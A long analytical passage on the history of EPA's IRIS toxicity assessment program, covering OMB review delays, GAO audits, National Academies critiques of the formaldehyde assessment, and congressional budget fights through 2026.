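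The first review also covered the questions that EPA would put to the peer reviewers, which gave the agencies some influence over the outside review. An unnamed scientist told the Union of Concerned Scientists that OMB had changed the questions for one panel, removing questions about whether the assessment adequately addressed risks to public health and adding some about whether EPA had gone too far. The claim comes from this one source, and outsiders couldn't check it because OMB kept the exchanges confidential.

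EPA and OMB changed the program's performance goal from the number of assessments finished to the number of drafts sent to OMB, on the grounds that EPA "relinquishes direct control of production dates" once a draft leaves the agency.

### What GAO found in 2008

EPA sent OMB 32 draft IRIS assessments in fiscal years 2006 and 2007 but completed only four assessments in those two years. In December 2007 it had 70 assessments open, 48 of them more than five years old. The first OMB review took seven and a half months on average, and 12 of the 16 drafts that had completed it took at least six months.

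OMB was responsible for only part of this. That December, 19 of the 70 open assessments were in one of its two reviews, and EPA staff were still writing 31. The gap between 32 drafts and four finished assessments makes the problem look worse than it was, because 13 of the drafts had gone to OMB only in the last three months of the period.

GAO also blamed EPA's management. Nobody worked on the chloroform assessment for at least two years. EPA spent more than four years on another assessment before concluding that there wasn't enough evidence to assess the chemical. The draft on tetrachloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, got through its first OMB review in about six months. The head of ORD then held it for almost two years while he and the staff argued over how to model the cancer risk and how to describe the uncertainty, on which EPA had no guidance yet.

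OMB's role is clearest in five assessments that it stopped. IRIS had always dealt with long-term exposure, but in 2004 EPA began assessing the effects of short-term exposure to five chemicals, partly to help carry out the Clean Air Act. EPA sent the drafts to OMB in the summer of 2006. OMB asked EPA to drop them, then ordered it to in 2007 without giving a reason. OMB also refused to count the five drafts toward EPA's performance goal, which lowered the agency's rating.

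The review was also secret, because OMB treated the agencies' comments and EPA's replies as internal deliberations. The first draft that the public or the peer reviewers saw already included changes other agencies had requested, but it did not show what had changed or why. GAO objected that some of those agencies would have to pay if the assessment led to regulation, and that readers could not tell whether a change had a scientific basis.

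### How one delay caused the next

An assessment can go out of date before EPA publishes it. If a draft waits a year or two, the agency has to search the literature again and analyze any new studies. EPA may also have adopted new guidelines or models in the meantime, and peer reviewers will expect it to use them. The revised draft then needs another round of internal, interagency and outside review, which takes long enough for more studies to appear. Staff also change during the delays, and at least four managers had worked on the nitrobenzene assessment since 1998. GAO thought such rework became a serious danger once an assessment took more than two years.

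The naphthalene assessment went through the whole cycle. EPA began a new cancer assessment in 2002 and had a draft ready for peer review in 2004. The Defense Department raised concerns, OMB asked to see the draft, and both suggested that EPA wait for more research. EPA went ahead with the peer review, but OMB still objected and told EPA to convene a second panel to recommend quick laboratory tests. The panel met in April 2005 and concluded that nobody could do the proposed research quickly, but OMB was not persuaded. When EPA decided to move on in September 2006, it found that its 1998 assessment of naphthalene's other health effects had also become outdated. It added those effects to the assessment and started a new draft, which it was still writing in September 2011.

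While an assessment is delayed, regulators have to use an old value or find another one. EPA's cancer value for formaldehyde dated from 1991, and its replacement was already late when the agency wrote a rule for plywood plants in 2004. EPA's air office decided that the old value no longer reflected the best science and instead used an estimate from an industry-funded institute, which put formaldehyde's potency about 2,400 times lower. The agency exempted some plants partly on that basis. A court struck down the exemptions in 2007 on other legal grounds.

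### Trichloroethylene, 1989 to 2011

EPA withdrew its cancer assessment of trichloroethylene (TCE) from IRIS in 1989, after peer reviewers questioned it, and did not start another until 1998. The White House had no formal process for reviewing IRIS drafts during those nine years.

In 2001 EPA published a draft that called the solvent TCE "highly likely to produce cancer in humans". It found TCE to be two to 40 times more carcinogenic than previously thought, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cancer Risk From Industrial Chemical Rises, Study Finds*. The Defense Department, the Energy Department and NASA opposed the draft and took their case directly to the White House. The draft also raised real scientific questions, because EPA had used new methods to combine the effects of TCE with those of the substances the body turns it into, and to estimate how much of each reaches the organs. EPA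 and the three agencies sponsored a review by the National Academies to help settle these questions.

The review panel disagreed with the agencies that had wanted to wait. In 2006 it reported that the evidence of cancer and other harm had become stronger since 2001, and it recommended that EPA finish the assessment with the data it had. More research would make the estimates more precise, but EPA didn't need it to produce a credible assessment. Two years later, EPA was still working on a new draft.

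EPA opened the new draft to public comment in November 2009 and planned a review by its Science Advisory Board. Inside EPA's *OMB, NASA Push Academy Review Of EPA Trichloroethylene Assessment* (2009) reported that the White House and NASA urged EPA to go back to the National Academies instead. EPA kept to its plan, and the Board reported in January 2011. EPA published the final assessment on September 28, almost fourteen years after starting it. By then, IRIS had contained no information for 22 years on trichloroethylene, the organic contaminant most often reported in American groundwater.

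Some of the added time improved the science. EPA's *Toxicological Review of Trichloroethylene Appendix I* (2011) records that the Board commended the updated model of how TCE moves through the body, the type of method that had caused trouble in 2001. But it is hard to argue that the five years after the National Academies' 2006 advice were necessary. An EPA official told the Los Angeles Times (2011) that the new values could affect cleanups at 761 Superfund sites. The values also gave the agency grounds to reconsider its drinking water limit.

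OMB's formal review cannot explain most of this delay, because EPA had not yet submitted its new draft on TCE by December 2007. The agencies had held up the 2001 draft without a formal veto, by appealing to the White House and supporting another round of review on partly legitimate questions.

### OMB's defense and GAO's answer

OMB defended the reviews in a letter that GAO printed with the 2008 audit. Susan Dudley, who headed the office that ran the reviews, also defended them in testimony to a House subcommittee that May (Dudley 2008, *Statement of Susan E. Dudley*). Both argued that review improved the assessments by letting EPA draw on the expertise of scientists elsewhere in the government. In the letter, OMB complained that GAO had measured how long the process took without asking whether the assessments had improved.

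GAO agreed that it had not judged the quality of the comments, but replied that nobody could say whether they had helped as long as OMB kept them secret. EPA officials said that some had been valuable, though they also described several rounds of correspondence over wording and organization. GAO cited a draft on dibutyl phthalate, a chemical used in cosmetics and toys, as a reason for doubt. The draft had passed both OMB reviews and was about to come out in 2007, but EPA suspended it after an environmental group and a Senate committee chair questioned its methods. It would have allowed more exposure than the existing assessment.

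OMB defended keeping the comments secret by arguing that officials speak less frankly if their comments will become public, and that the law protects such deliberations. GAO answered that the legal privilege lets an agency resist a demand for documents in court but doesn't stop it from releasing them. The comments were supposed to be about science anyway. Officials at the Defense Department, the Energy Department and NASA told GAO that they did not object to publication, which makes OMB's argument seem rather weak.

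Dudley also pointed out that OMB had supported budget increases of more than 450 percent for IRIS since 2000, which makes it unlikely that OMB simply wanted to end the program. But extra money for writing drafts was of limited use if the drafts then waited for permission to proceed.

Her best argument starts from the Red Book's point that risk assessment involves policy judgments. If EPA has to choose how cautious to be, she argues, it should not choose alone. This is a good reason for the White House to help write general guidelines, but a poor one for negotiating each chemical's assessment in private with agencies that might have to clean up the chemical. OMB tried to write such guidelines for the whole government, but gave up after a National Academies committee severely criticized its proposal in 2007.

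EPA's first response to GAO's audit made matters worse. In April 2008 it adopted a process that let other agencies declare a chemical "mission critical" and have its assessment suspended for up to 18 months while they did more research. The new rules expressly kept agencies' comments out of the public record. GAO warned that assessments would take six to eight years under this process. GAO had suggested that EPA announce its plans two years ahead so that anyone could fill gaps in the research before an assessment began.

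### What changed in 2009

In May 2009, under a new administration, EPA took over managing both interagency reviews. It could now decide when a draft was ready for peer review or publication. The other agencies and the White House could still comment, but they had 45 days for each review, and EPA published what they wrote. They could no longer suspend an assessment to do research. EPA planned to finish most assessments in 23 months.

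EPA completed 16 assessments in the first year and a half and then only four in fiscal year 2011. GAO found that the early increase came mostly from clearing old work. Of the 20 assessments EPA finished by September 2011, 17 had been in progress for at least five years. The table compares EPA's time limits with the average number of days each stage took after the change. Some of the averages cover very few assessments, and those for drafting cover only one assessment of each kind.

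| Stage | Limit | Standard | Moderately complex | Exceptionally complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 345 | 675 | 352 | 506 |
| Review within EPA | 60 | 91 | 141 | 109 |
| First interagency review | 45 | 73 | 69 | 114 |
| Peer review and revision | 165 | 294 | 442 | 523 |
| Final reviews and posting | 75 | 80 | 92 | 155 |

Officials at other agencies complained that the faster pace left them too little time, and NASA asked OMB to set up a working group on the issue. EPA officials told GAO that OMB wanted its old role back, and that this was why OMB had gone more than a year without approving EPA's replies to two Information Quality Act challenges against IRIS drafts. OMB staff said they had sent comments and were waiting for EPA. Shudtz (2012), in *GAO Releases New Report on IRIS*, called the dispute "a pure power grab" by OMB, though he admitted the details were fuzzy.

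GAO's *EPA Health Risk Assessments* (2011) warned that the new process was easy to change because no law or regulation required it. In early January 2021, near the end of the first Trump administration, OMB gave the White House the final say over IRIS values again, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *White House Added Political Review Process for Scientific Assessments of Chemicals* (2021).

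### Which part did the harm

In 2009 EPA kept interagency review but ended its secrecy and OMB's power to hold a draft, so the change is a rough test of how much those features slowed the old process. The first review then took two to four months on average, down from seven and a half. That is still slower than EPA intended, but the delay is tolerable because the comments are sometimes useful. On perchlorate, for example, the National Academies panel proposed a weaker standard than EPA's first assessment had implied, so the Pentagon's objections weren't simply self-serving. Shudtz would abolish the separate reviews and have agencies comment alongside companies and the public, which would end the agencies' privileged position but probably save only a few months.

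Keeping the comments secret mainly damaged trust, but it also made it easier for OMB to hold a draft, since OMB never had to defend its reasons in public. Publishing the comments would not have been enough to save the five short-term assessments or move the naphthalene assessment forward, because the harm in those cases came from OMB's power to withhold approval indefinitely. A deadline, or a rule that EPA could proceed after answering the comments, would have let reviewers object without letting them stop the work.

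But taking that power away did not make IRIS fast. In the decade before GAO's 2008 audit, EPA never finished more than 11 assessments a year, though its own user survey had indicated a need for about 50. After 2009, peer review and the revisions that followed ran four to twelve months over the limit, a much longer delay than in the first interagency review.

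## How outside scientists judged IRIS

Peer review kept running over its time limit after 2009, and it also brought IRIS its most serious critics. Committees of the National Research Council were harder to dismiss than companies and polluting agencies, which had money at stake when they objected to a draft. For about a decade, the committees had told EPA that its drafts did not explain how the staff had reached their conclusions. In 2011 a committee reviewing the formaldehyde assessment repeated this criticism at length, which drew the attention of Congress.

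### Formaldehyde goes to the National Academies

Formaldehyde is a gas that escapes from the glue in plywood, cabinets and laminate flooring. Cigarettes, cars and gas stoves also emit it, and the human body makes it. IRIS first published an estimate of its cancer risk around 1990, based on nasal tumors in rats. The estimate was an added lifetime risk of 1.3 in 100,000 for each microgram per cubic meter of air, according to the National Academies' *Review of EPA's 2022 Draft Formaldehyde Assessment* (2023). EPA began a reassessment in 1998 and released a draft of roughly 1,000 pages in June 2010. The draft linked formaldehyde to leukemia and Hodgkin lymphoma as well as to cancers of the nose and throat.

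EPA could have sent the draft to its own Science Advisory Board, as it did with trichloroethylene. But in 2009 David Vitter, a Republican senator from Louisiana, blocked the confirmation of Paul Anastas, President Obama's choice to run ORD. He relented only after EPA agreed to have the National Academies, the Council's parent organization, review the draft. EPA's official reasons were that the assessment was complex and important for regulation. Those were good reasons, and Vitter had no say over what the committee would conclude.

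### What the 2011 review faulted

The National Research Council committee reviewed EPA's draft but did not assess formaldehyde itself. In its report, *Review of the Environmental Protection Agency's Draft IRIS Assessment of Formaldehyde* (2011), it often found that a reader could not tell whether the draft supported EPA's conclusions. The draft had little on methods beyond a brief introductory chapter. It was repetitive and sometimes contradictory. In some passages EPA assumed that inhaled formaldehyde stays in the upper airway, and in others that it travels through the body.

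EPA had not said how it chose its studies, and the committee disagreed with some of the choices. One was a survey of health complaints among residents of mobile homes and conventional houses, whose participants may not have been typical. Another was a study of asthma in young children that had probably counted wheezing from ordinary infections as asthma. EPA had also set aside an unusually large body of animal data on damage to the nose.

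The committee mainly criticized how EPA weighed the evidence. In its draft, EPA described study after study without judging their quality, then stated a conclusion. It called the evidence of harm to women's reproduction "convincing" when a small number of studies only suggested it, and it overstated the evidence of harm to the nervous system. The committee thought EPA's conclusion on leukemia appeared to rest on a "subjective view of the overall data". Inhaled formaldehyde reacts with the lining of the airways and is unlikely to reach the blood intact, so nobody could explain how it would cause cancer in the bone marrow.

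The committee accepted much of the draft. It knew of no important study that EPA had missed. It agreed that formaldehyde causes cancers of the nose, nasal cavity and upper throat, and that EPA had picked a reasonable study of factory workers for its calculations. It concluded that EPA had not made the case that formaldehyde causes leukemia, but it did not rule out the link, and it even considered EPA's decision to calculate a unit risk for leukemia defensible under the agency's guidelines. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had already concluded in 2009 that formaldehyde causes leukemia.

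The committee also told EPA not to delay the formaldehyde assessment while the agency developed better methods. The committee wanted a shorter text, clear criteria for including studies, standard evidence tables, a uniform evaluation of every important study, and reasons for each choice and conclusion.

A final chapter, which the National Research Council called a roadmap, covered IRIS as a whole. In the procedure EPA adopted in 2009, the committee found six steps for reviewing a draft but almost nothing on how to write one. EPA had reformed the review process, which its opponents had abused, but had neglected the drafting that its own staff controlled.

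The Center for Progressive Reform's *New NAS report breathes life into EPA's IRIS program* objects that the committee went beyond its charge by criticizing the whole program. That seems too strict, because earlier committees had found the same faults in other drafts, and fixing them one chemical at a time had not worked. The chapter criticizing the whole program was the part of the report that Congress took up. The House Science Committee (2011) held a hearing on it that July. In a report accompanying the 2012 spending law, Congress then told EPA to adopt the recommendations as appropriate and asked the Council to check on the agency's progress.

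### Systematic review, step by step

The remedy was systematic review, a method that medical researchers use to decide what a body of studies shows. Its central idea is that reviewers commit to their methods before they know what the evidence will show. The National Research Council's *Review of EPA's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) Process* (2014) describes how the method would work for chemicals. EPA could use it, for example, to assess whether formaldehyde in homes gives children asthma.

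The staff first search broadly for every harm anyone has linked to formaldehyde. They list each harm in a table with the available human, animal and laboratory studies, then decide which harms deserve a full review. If asthma does, they write a precise question that specifies which children to consider, what exposure, what comparison group and what counts as asthma.

Next, the staff write a protocol that lists the databases and search terms they will use, the rules for including a study, and how they will judge its quality. Publishing the protocol first lets outsiders object before anyone knows the answer and makes it harder for the staff to drop a study because they dislike its result.

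Reviewers then search the literature. Ideally, two people screen the results independently, and the final document records how many studies were excluded at each stage and why. The 2011 committee offered as a model a review of a lung drug that showed readers how 3,153 articles were narrowed to the 11 it included.

The staff evaluate each remaining study with the same form. They look especially for risk of bias, meaning features of a study's design that could push its result in one direction. Even a careful study can be biased in this way. For example, researchers could measure formaldehyde accurately in a thousand homes and still get a misleading answer if the families who agreed to take part were the ones already worried about their children's breathing.

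After that they combine the evidence, first within the human studies and the animal studies separately and then across both, using what scientists know about how the chemical acts. They choose a standard phrase for the strength of the evidence and explain the choice. They calculate a toxicity value only if the evidence is fairly strong, and they prefer to use several studies rather than picking one.

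Combining the evidence still takes judgment. The 2014 committee said EPA could either explain its experts' judgments better or adopt a more formal scoring system, and EPA chose the first. Two competent teams could follow the same protocol on leukemia and still reach different conclusions when they combine the evidence, but readers could at least see where they disagreed, which was nearly impossible with the 2010 draft.

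### The verdicts of 2014 and 2018

In 2014 the Council found "substantial improvements" in IRIS. EPA had shortened its documents, replaced long descriptions with tables, drafted a staff handbook and formed teams of specialists to keep assessments consistent. The committee still wanted EPA to check each study properly for bias and set firm points at which it would stop revising. It also worried that EPA's new openness to outside comment would favor groups that could afford to comment.

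The staff may not have welcomed all this at first. The American Chemistry Council has quoted an internal email from a week after the 2011 review, in which the head of IRIS wrote that he did "not wish to restructure documents already drafted". According to the trade group, he told managers to address only two of the recommendations. But the trade group was an opponent of IRIS and chose which lines to quote, and the committee had advised something close to finishing existing drafts in the case of formaldehyde.

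The National Academies' *Progress Toward Transforming the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) Program* (2018) was even more favorable. The committee judged the new process "dramatically more systematic, transparent, and scientifically defensible" than the one behind the 2010 draft. It also approved of keeping IRIS in the science office, because standards in medicine call for the people who review evidence to be independent of those who use it to make decisions. The Red Book, by contrast, had advised against moving assessors into a separate organization, though it recommended keeping the two tasks distinct.

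There are reasons to treat the praise with some caution. The committee based it on a day-and-a-half workshop, at which EPA presented its own reforms, and on a handful of recent documents. Jonathan Samet, a public health researcher, chaired the committees of 2011, 2014 and 2018, so their verdicts are easy to compare but not fully independent. The National Academies also recorded several problems. EPA still had not finished the handbook and did not show the committee a draft. It was searching the literature before settling its protocols, which defeats much of the purpose of having them. Its staff was also shrinking while learning the new methods.

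### The second draft, 2012 to 2024

EPA began revising the formaldehyde assessment in 2012 and finished a new draft in 2017. It suspended the work in 2018, resumed it in 2021, and released the resulting draft in April 2022. The 2011 committee had asked for a much shorter text, but the new draft filled three volumes of 789, 1,059 and 192 pages, about twice the length of the old one.

A new committee of the National Academies reported in August 2023 that the evidence supported EPA's conclusions about cancer and other harms. It found that the cancer calculation followed EPA's guidelines, and it agreed with EPA that the leukemia data were too weak to include in the unit risk.

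The committee also found familiar faults. EPA had scattered its methods across the three volumes and had not always applied its criteria consistently. The committee tried to retrace how EPA had handled one irritation study, a two-page paper from 1984, and had trouble understanding why EPA had chosen it. EPA's staff had read the data off a published graph. The committee wanted EPA to reorganize the document so that readers could find the methods for each harm.

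The committee also objected that EPA had not written protocols in advance. This was partly a result of the delay, because protocols had become standard practice while EPA was preparing the draft. The committee acknowledged that it had no fixed benchmark to judge by.

EPA published the final assessment in August 2024. It concluded that inhaling formaldehyde can cause two cancers of the nose and upper throat as well as myeloid leukemia, according to *EPA Releases Toxicological Review of Formaldehyde* (2024), a notice from AIHA, a professional association for workplace health specialists. For harms other than cancer, EPA set a reference concentration (the airborne counterpart of a reference dose) of 7 micrograms per cubic meter. E&E News' *EPA doubles down on link between formaldehyde and cancer* reports that EPA kept the values from the 2022 draft despite industry pressure.

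After 26 years of reassessment, the new cancer value was about 1 in 100,000 per microgram per cubic meter, close to the figure of 1.3 in 100,000 from around 1990. EPA's air office had abandoned that older figure in 2004 as outdated and adopted a far lower one. The new value deserves more confidence than the 1990 figure because it rests on data from factory workers instead of rats.

### Do cautious assumptions multiply?

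Another scientific complaint is that IRIS's "safe" levels are too low. Fotouhi argued in a 2026 memo that IRIS chose the cautious option at every step, and that these choices together can produce a level far below what occurs in nature.

Suppose rats can take 10 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight every day without visible harm. Assessors conventionally divide that dose by ten because people may be more sensitive than rats, by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others, and by another ten if important studies are missing.

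10 ÷ (10 × 10 × 10) = 0.01 milligrams per kilogram per day

Each factor of ten is supposed to be large enough for nearly every chemical. Applying all three therefore protects against a chemical that needs a large factor for all three unknowns, and few chemicals do. Suppose the factor needed for each unknown is typically 1 and exceeds 10 for only one chemical in 20. If the three needed factors vary independently and their logarithms follow a bell curve, a combined factor of about 54 would be enough for 19 chemicals in 20, and 1,000 would be enough for about 998 in 1,000. Someone who wanted 95 percent confidence but applied the factor of 1,000 would have set the limit almost 20 times too low.

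Those assumptions are invented, and they favor the critics' case. Small animals clear many chemicals from their bodies faster than people do, so the typical factor between rats and people is probably above 1. The allowance for sensitive people is needed because infants and people with asthma are certain to be among those exposed, and a limit that protects only a typical adult would leave them at risk. The third factor of ten allows for missing data, because a no-effect dose covers only the harms that somebody looked for. If a later study finds that 1 milligram damages a developing fetus, that whole factor will have been needed.

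Assessors can also use smaller factors when they know more. For formaldehyde, the 2011 committee supported a factor of 3 for sensitive people, because the key studies had already included children and people with asthma. It supported a factor of 1, meaning no adjustment, for missing data. Studies of people need no factor for the difference between rats and humans. The combined factor in such a case is 3, compared with a possible 1,000 for a poorly studied chemical.

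So the charge is strongest for little-studied chemicals, and for readers who take a reference dose as a prediction of where harm begins. In cancer values, the caution comes mainly from using an upper bound instead, as with ethylene oxide. The 2014 committee sensibly advised EPA to publish a central estimate beside the cautious one, so that users could see how much of the number was caution. That would have answered much of Fotouhi's complaint while leaving toxicity assessment with IRIS. His remedy, letting each program office make these judgments, would not provide any of the missing data.

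### How both sides used the reviews

In March 2022, when EPA described its new draft as a fresh start, the American Chemistry Council was still citing the 2011 review against the agency. On the day the 2023 review came out, the trade group published *National Academies of Science, Engineering, and Medicine (NASEM) Committee on EPA's Draft* (2023), a list of nearly 50 excerpts labeled key critiques. Many are substantial, but others only record that the committee had not done its own assessment of formaldehyde, which it was not asked to do, and one mentions "opportunities to strengthen and clarify" the draft. The list omits the finding that the evidence supported EPA's conclusions, which the Academies' own announcement, *New Report Provides Scientific Review of EPA's Draft Formaldehyde Assessment* (Fuller, 2023), put near the top. A year later the American Chemistry Council (2024) called the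 final version "unfit for regulatory decision-making", partly on the grounds that EPA had failed to heed its peer reviewers.

In December 2024, EPA's chemicals office completed an evaluation of formaldehyde under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main law on chemicals in commerce. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency proposed to stop relying on the IRIS values in that evaluation. It would instead use a starting point of 0.3 parts per million for short-term exposure and an uncertainty factor of 1, according to CIRS Group's *U.S. EPA Releases Draft Update on Formaldehyde Risk Calculation, Seeks Public Comments*. That starting point is roughly 370 micrograms per cubic meter, about 50 times the IRIS reference concentration, though the IRIS figure is meant for a lifetime of exposure.

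EPA's *Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* presents the change as following the recommendations of peer reviewers, including the National Academies. This overstates the Academies' support. Their 2011 committee encouraged EPA to try other ways of extrapolating to low doses, and their 2023 committee acknowledged that such extrapolation is uncertain. But the 2023 committee accepted EPA's method for the cancer value and proposed no other number. EPA also cited two of its own advisory panels, so its case does not depend on the Academies alone.

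Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco's Program on Reproductive Health and the Environment found at least five points on which the proposal followed requests the industry had made in May 2024 (*EPA's proposed changes to its formaldehyde risk evaluation echo chemical industry demands*, 2025). In a letter to EPA's administrator, California's state toxicologists objected that the revision used no new science (OEHHA, 2026). The California Attorney General and other states called the rejection of the IRIS values arbitrary and asked EPA to withdraw the draft. The comment period closed in February 2026 with the matter unsettled.

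Peer review gave opponents of IRIS time as well as quotations. *The Delay Game* (2013), a report from environmental advocates, accuses the chemical industry of winning by "raising repeated questions about scientific studies". But on formaldehyde, the two Academies reviews took a little over two of the fourteen years between the 2010 draft and the final version. EPA spent about five years on its first revision and then stopped work for about three. Outside review gave the agency a reason to start over, but most of the wait came from the agency's own slowness and the suspension.

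The reviews improved IRIS. By 2018 it had methods that its harshest scientific critics were willing to defend, and EPA later published the formaldehyde assessment with an outside committee's support for its main findings. But the Academies asked their committees to look for weaknesses, not to propose alternative toxicity values. A committee could therefore endorse an assessment briefly and criticize it at length, and anyone who wanted to discard the assessment could quote the criticism.

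## How Congress funded IRIS and what the money bought

The National Academies could ask EPA for better assessments, but Congress had to fund the staff who wrote them. Congress had never passed a law creating IRIS, so it had never settled how large the program should be. The money came from the annual spending bill that covers EPA, which supporters and opponents of IRIS both tried to use to decide the program's future.

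### What a spending bill can order

Congress divides EPA's money among about ten accounts, and the Science and Technology account pays for research. The law usually gives a lump sum for the account and little detail, so most of the instructions are in the accompanying documents. The House and Senate appropriations committees each write a report on their version of the bill, and an explanatory statement accompanies the final compromise. In these documents, the committees list amounts for individual programs and say what they direct, expect or encourage agencies to do.

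The Supreme Court held in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) that instructions in committee reports do not legally bind agencies. The Indian Health Service had closed a program for disabled children that it had been funding from a lump sum, and the Court ruled that it could spend the money on other permitted purposes. Agencies usually follow the reports anyway, because the same committees decide their funding again the next year. The committees also expect notice before an agency "reprograms" money, or moves it from one program to another.

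Congress can be stricter by adding a rider, a condition in the law itself on how an agency may use its money. For example, a rider in the House committee's bill for fiscal year 2026 would bar EPA from spending money to complete a pesticide decision on ethylene oxide unless the head of the Food and Drug Administration certified that the decision would not harm the supply of the gas for sterilizing medical products.

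### More money, fewer assessments

Committee reports could help IRIS as well as hurt it. In 2000 a Senate committee, worried that regulators were using outdated science, used its report to direct EPA to find out how many IRIS assessments it needed to update or add. IRIS funding then rose more than fivefold in seven years. The figures below come from GAO's 2008 audit.

| Fiscal year | Funding ($ million) | Full-time staff | Assessments completed | Drafts sent to OMB |
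|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1.7 | 7.8 | 5 | – |
| 2001 | 1.9 | 7.8 | 7 | – |
| 2002 | 6.7 | 7.8 | 3 | – |
| 2003 | 2.3 | 12.8 | 11 | – |
| 2004 | 6.9 | 27 | 4 | 1 |
| 2005 | 8.2 | 37 | 4 | 5 |
| 2006 | 8.4 | 37 | 2 | 16 |
| 2007 | 9.6 | 37 | 2 | 16 |

The jump in 2002 came from $5 million that House and Senate negotiators set aside to speed up work on IRIS values. EPA gave that money to its program offices, which were then leading many of the assessments.

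In 2003 EPA completed 11 assessments with the equivalent of 12.8 full-time staff. In 2007 it completed two with 37 staff, or about one-sixteenth as many assessments per person.

That comparison exaggerates the decline, partly because 2003 was the best of the eight years and 2007 was tied for the worst. From 2000 to 2003, EPA completed 26 assessments with about 36 staff-years of work, and from 2004 to 2007 it completed 12 with 138, so output per person fell by a factor of about eight. The early staff figures are probably also too low, because the count of 7.8 seems to leave out scientists in EPA's program and regional offices, who led assessments voluntarily until EPA centralized the work in ORD.

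The number of completed assessments also lags behind the work. Many of the assessments that EPA finished after 2009 had been in progress for at least five years, so some of what the larger staff wrote in 2006 and 2007 appeared only later. If drafts sent to OMB count as output, the 2007 staff produced 0.43 drafts per person, about half the 2003 rate of completions. But these drafts mostly covered the easier chemicals. EPA had planned to send ten major assessments out for review in 2006 and 2007, but only two of them had reached OMB by December 2007.

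The money bought work, though much of it was still waiting in a queue, and not enough to keep the database current. By 2003, EPA had screened 460 of the database's entries and found new research that might change or add to 287 of them, but by 2007 it had begun reassessing only a few. It started no new assessments in 2006 or 2007 because of the backlog, which two of the program offices that relied on IRIS had asked it to clear first.

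IRIS cost only about 0.1 percent of EPA's budget in 2007. EPA had paid for part of the program's growth by moving money from its other programs, which it probably would not have done if its leaders had wanted IRIS to shrink.

### The cuts that Congress refused

From 2017, EPA's leaders wanted IRIS to shrink. For fiscal years 2018 and 2019, the administration requested about $22 million a year for EPA's work on human health risk assessment, which included IRIS. The 2017 budget had been $40.5 million. HSToday, a security news site, reported, citing a later GAO audit, that IRIS's share would have fallen from $20.8 million to about $12 million.

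In late 2017, Senate appropriators proposed ending IRIS as a separate program and moving its work to the part of EPA that administers the Toxic Substances Control Act. The final agreement for 2018 instead kept funding for health risk assessment at its 2017 level, and Congress did the same for 2019. Congress gave these instructions in the explanatory statements, not in the laws themselves.

IRIS staff had little security even though the program's budget stayed level. IRIS officials told GAO that the proposed cuts made them doubt whether they would have the resources to take on more assessments, according to EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication. EPA was also assigning IRIS staff to work under the Toxic Substances Control Act. GAO found that EPA's leaders had the program stop its assessment process for about half of 2018, although its funding was intact. In March 2019, GAO lowered its rating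 of their commitment to IRIS.

Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that advises chemical companies, suggested a less hostile explanation. Congress set deadlines for evaluating chemicals when it amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016, but no law required EPA to produce IRIS assessments. An administrator short of toxicologists would naturally assign them to the work with legal deadlines. This explains the reassignments fairly well, but not why EPA asked Congress for less money while it was short of staff.

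The refusals still mattered because a 40 percent cut would have been hard to reverse once people who know how to assess chemicals had left. IRIS later had enough staff to resume the formaldehyde assessment and finish it in 2024.

### Arsenic and the use of report language

Committees could also slow a single assessment without changing the budget. The best-known case is arsenic, which occurs naturally in groundwater and was long used in pesticides. In a draft assessment released in 2010, EPA estimated that arsenic was about 17 times as potent a carcinogen as the existing IRIS value indicated. In the report accompanying the 2012 spending law, which also covered the formaldehyde review, Congress told EPA to have the National Academies review arsenic too. EPA started the assessment over and did not publish a final version until January 2025.

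Congress caused only part of that delay. EPA was also adopting systematic review at the time, and arsenic has an enormous literature. But the instruction was easy for its sponsors to get, because it was a passage in a long report and no member of Congress had to vote on arsenic.

The House committee addressed arsenic again in its report on the 2026 bill, excerpted in the National Academies' *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026). The committee directed that nobody use an IRIS assessment as the basis for a regulation, permit or enforcement action. It also told EPA not to complete any assessment, "including but not limited to" those for arsenic and formaldehyde, if its toxicity value is at or below background levels in air, water, soil or sediment.

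EPA had completed both assessments by then, so the second instruction came too late for the two chemicals it named. It is also a poor scientific test. Arsenic in well water can cause cancer whether it came from a factory or from the local rock. A regulator may reasonably decide not to make a town clean its soil to below natural levels, but that decision is about cost and feasibility. The committee was asking the scientists to make that decision in advance by changing their estimate of the harm.

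### House and Senate split over fiscal 2026

In its 2026 bill, the House committee tried to end IRIS by prohibiting funding for the program and barring EPA from using its assessments, much as the No IRIS Act would. The American Chemistry Council, the trade group behind many of the complaints, praised these provisions (*ACC Applauds House Appropriations Committee for Advancing Sound Science in Federal Rulemaking*, 2025). House bills for 2024 and 2025 had also included restrictions on IRIS. The 2026 bill would also have cut EPA's science account by nearly 31 percent, according to AGU (2025), a society of earth and space scientists.

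The Senate Appropriations Committee, also under Republican control, took the opposite side that July. EPA had just announced that it would close ORD, the office that housed IRIS. The committee wrote in *Senate Report 119-46* that it was "appalled", and complained that EPA had neither proposed the closure in its budget request nor given the notice that reprogramming rules required. It directed EPA to halt the closure immediately and, if the administration still wanted to close the office, to ask Congress in the next year's budget.

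The senators tried to use stronger tools than a report. They planned to write EPA's table of program amounts into the law, which would have made the amounts binding. They moved the administrator's own office into a separate account with $107.9 million, compared with the $183.8 million EPA had spent on the same operations the year before. They offered to reconsider if EPA took its relationship with the committee more seriously. *Senate spending bills take Trump to task* (Downs, Picon and Bogardus, 2025) reported that the bill also required EPA to keep ORD's staff at its 2021 level. The committee approved all this with only two members opposed.

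EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, had already promised at a Senate hearing in May to fulfill every obligation in law. Hill Heat's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request for the Environmental Protection Agency* (2025) records the exchange. When a senator remarked that more specific appropriations leave less doubt about what Congress wants, Zeldin agreed and said that if lawmakers wanted a specific action, "Congress can give an obligation to an agency". By that standard, EPA had no obligation to IRIS.

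### What the 2026 law required

The compromise became law on January 23, 2026. It gave EPA $8.82 billion, more than twice the $4.16 billion the president requested. The science account received $744.2 million, 1.6 percent less than the year before. By keeping that account near its previous level, Congress refused nearly all of the $748.8 million in savings that EPA had advertised when it announced the end of ORD.

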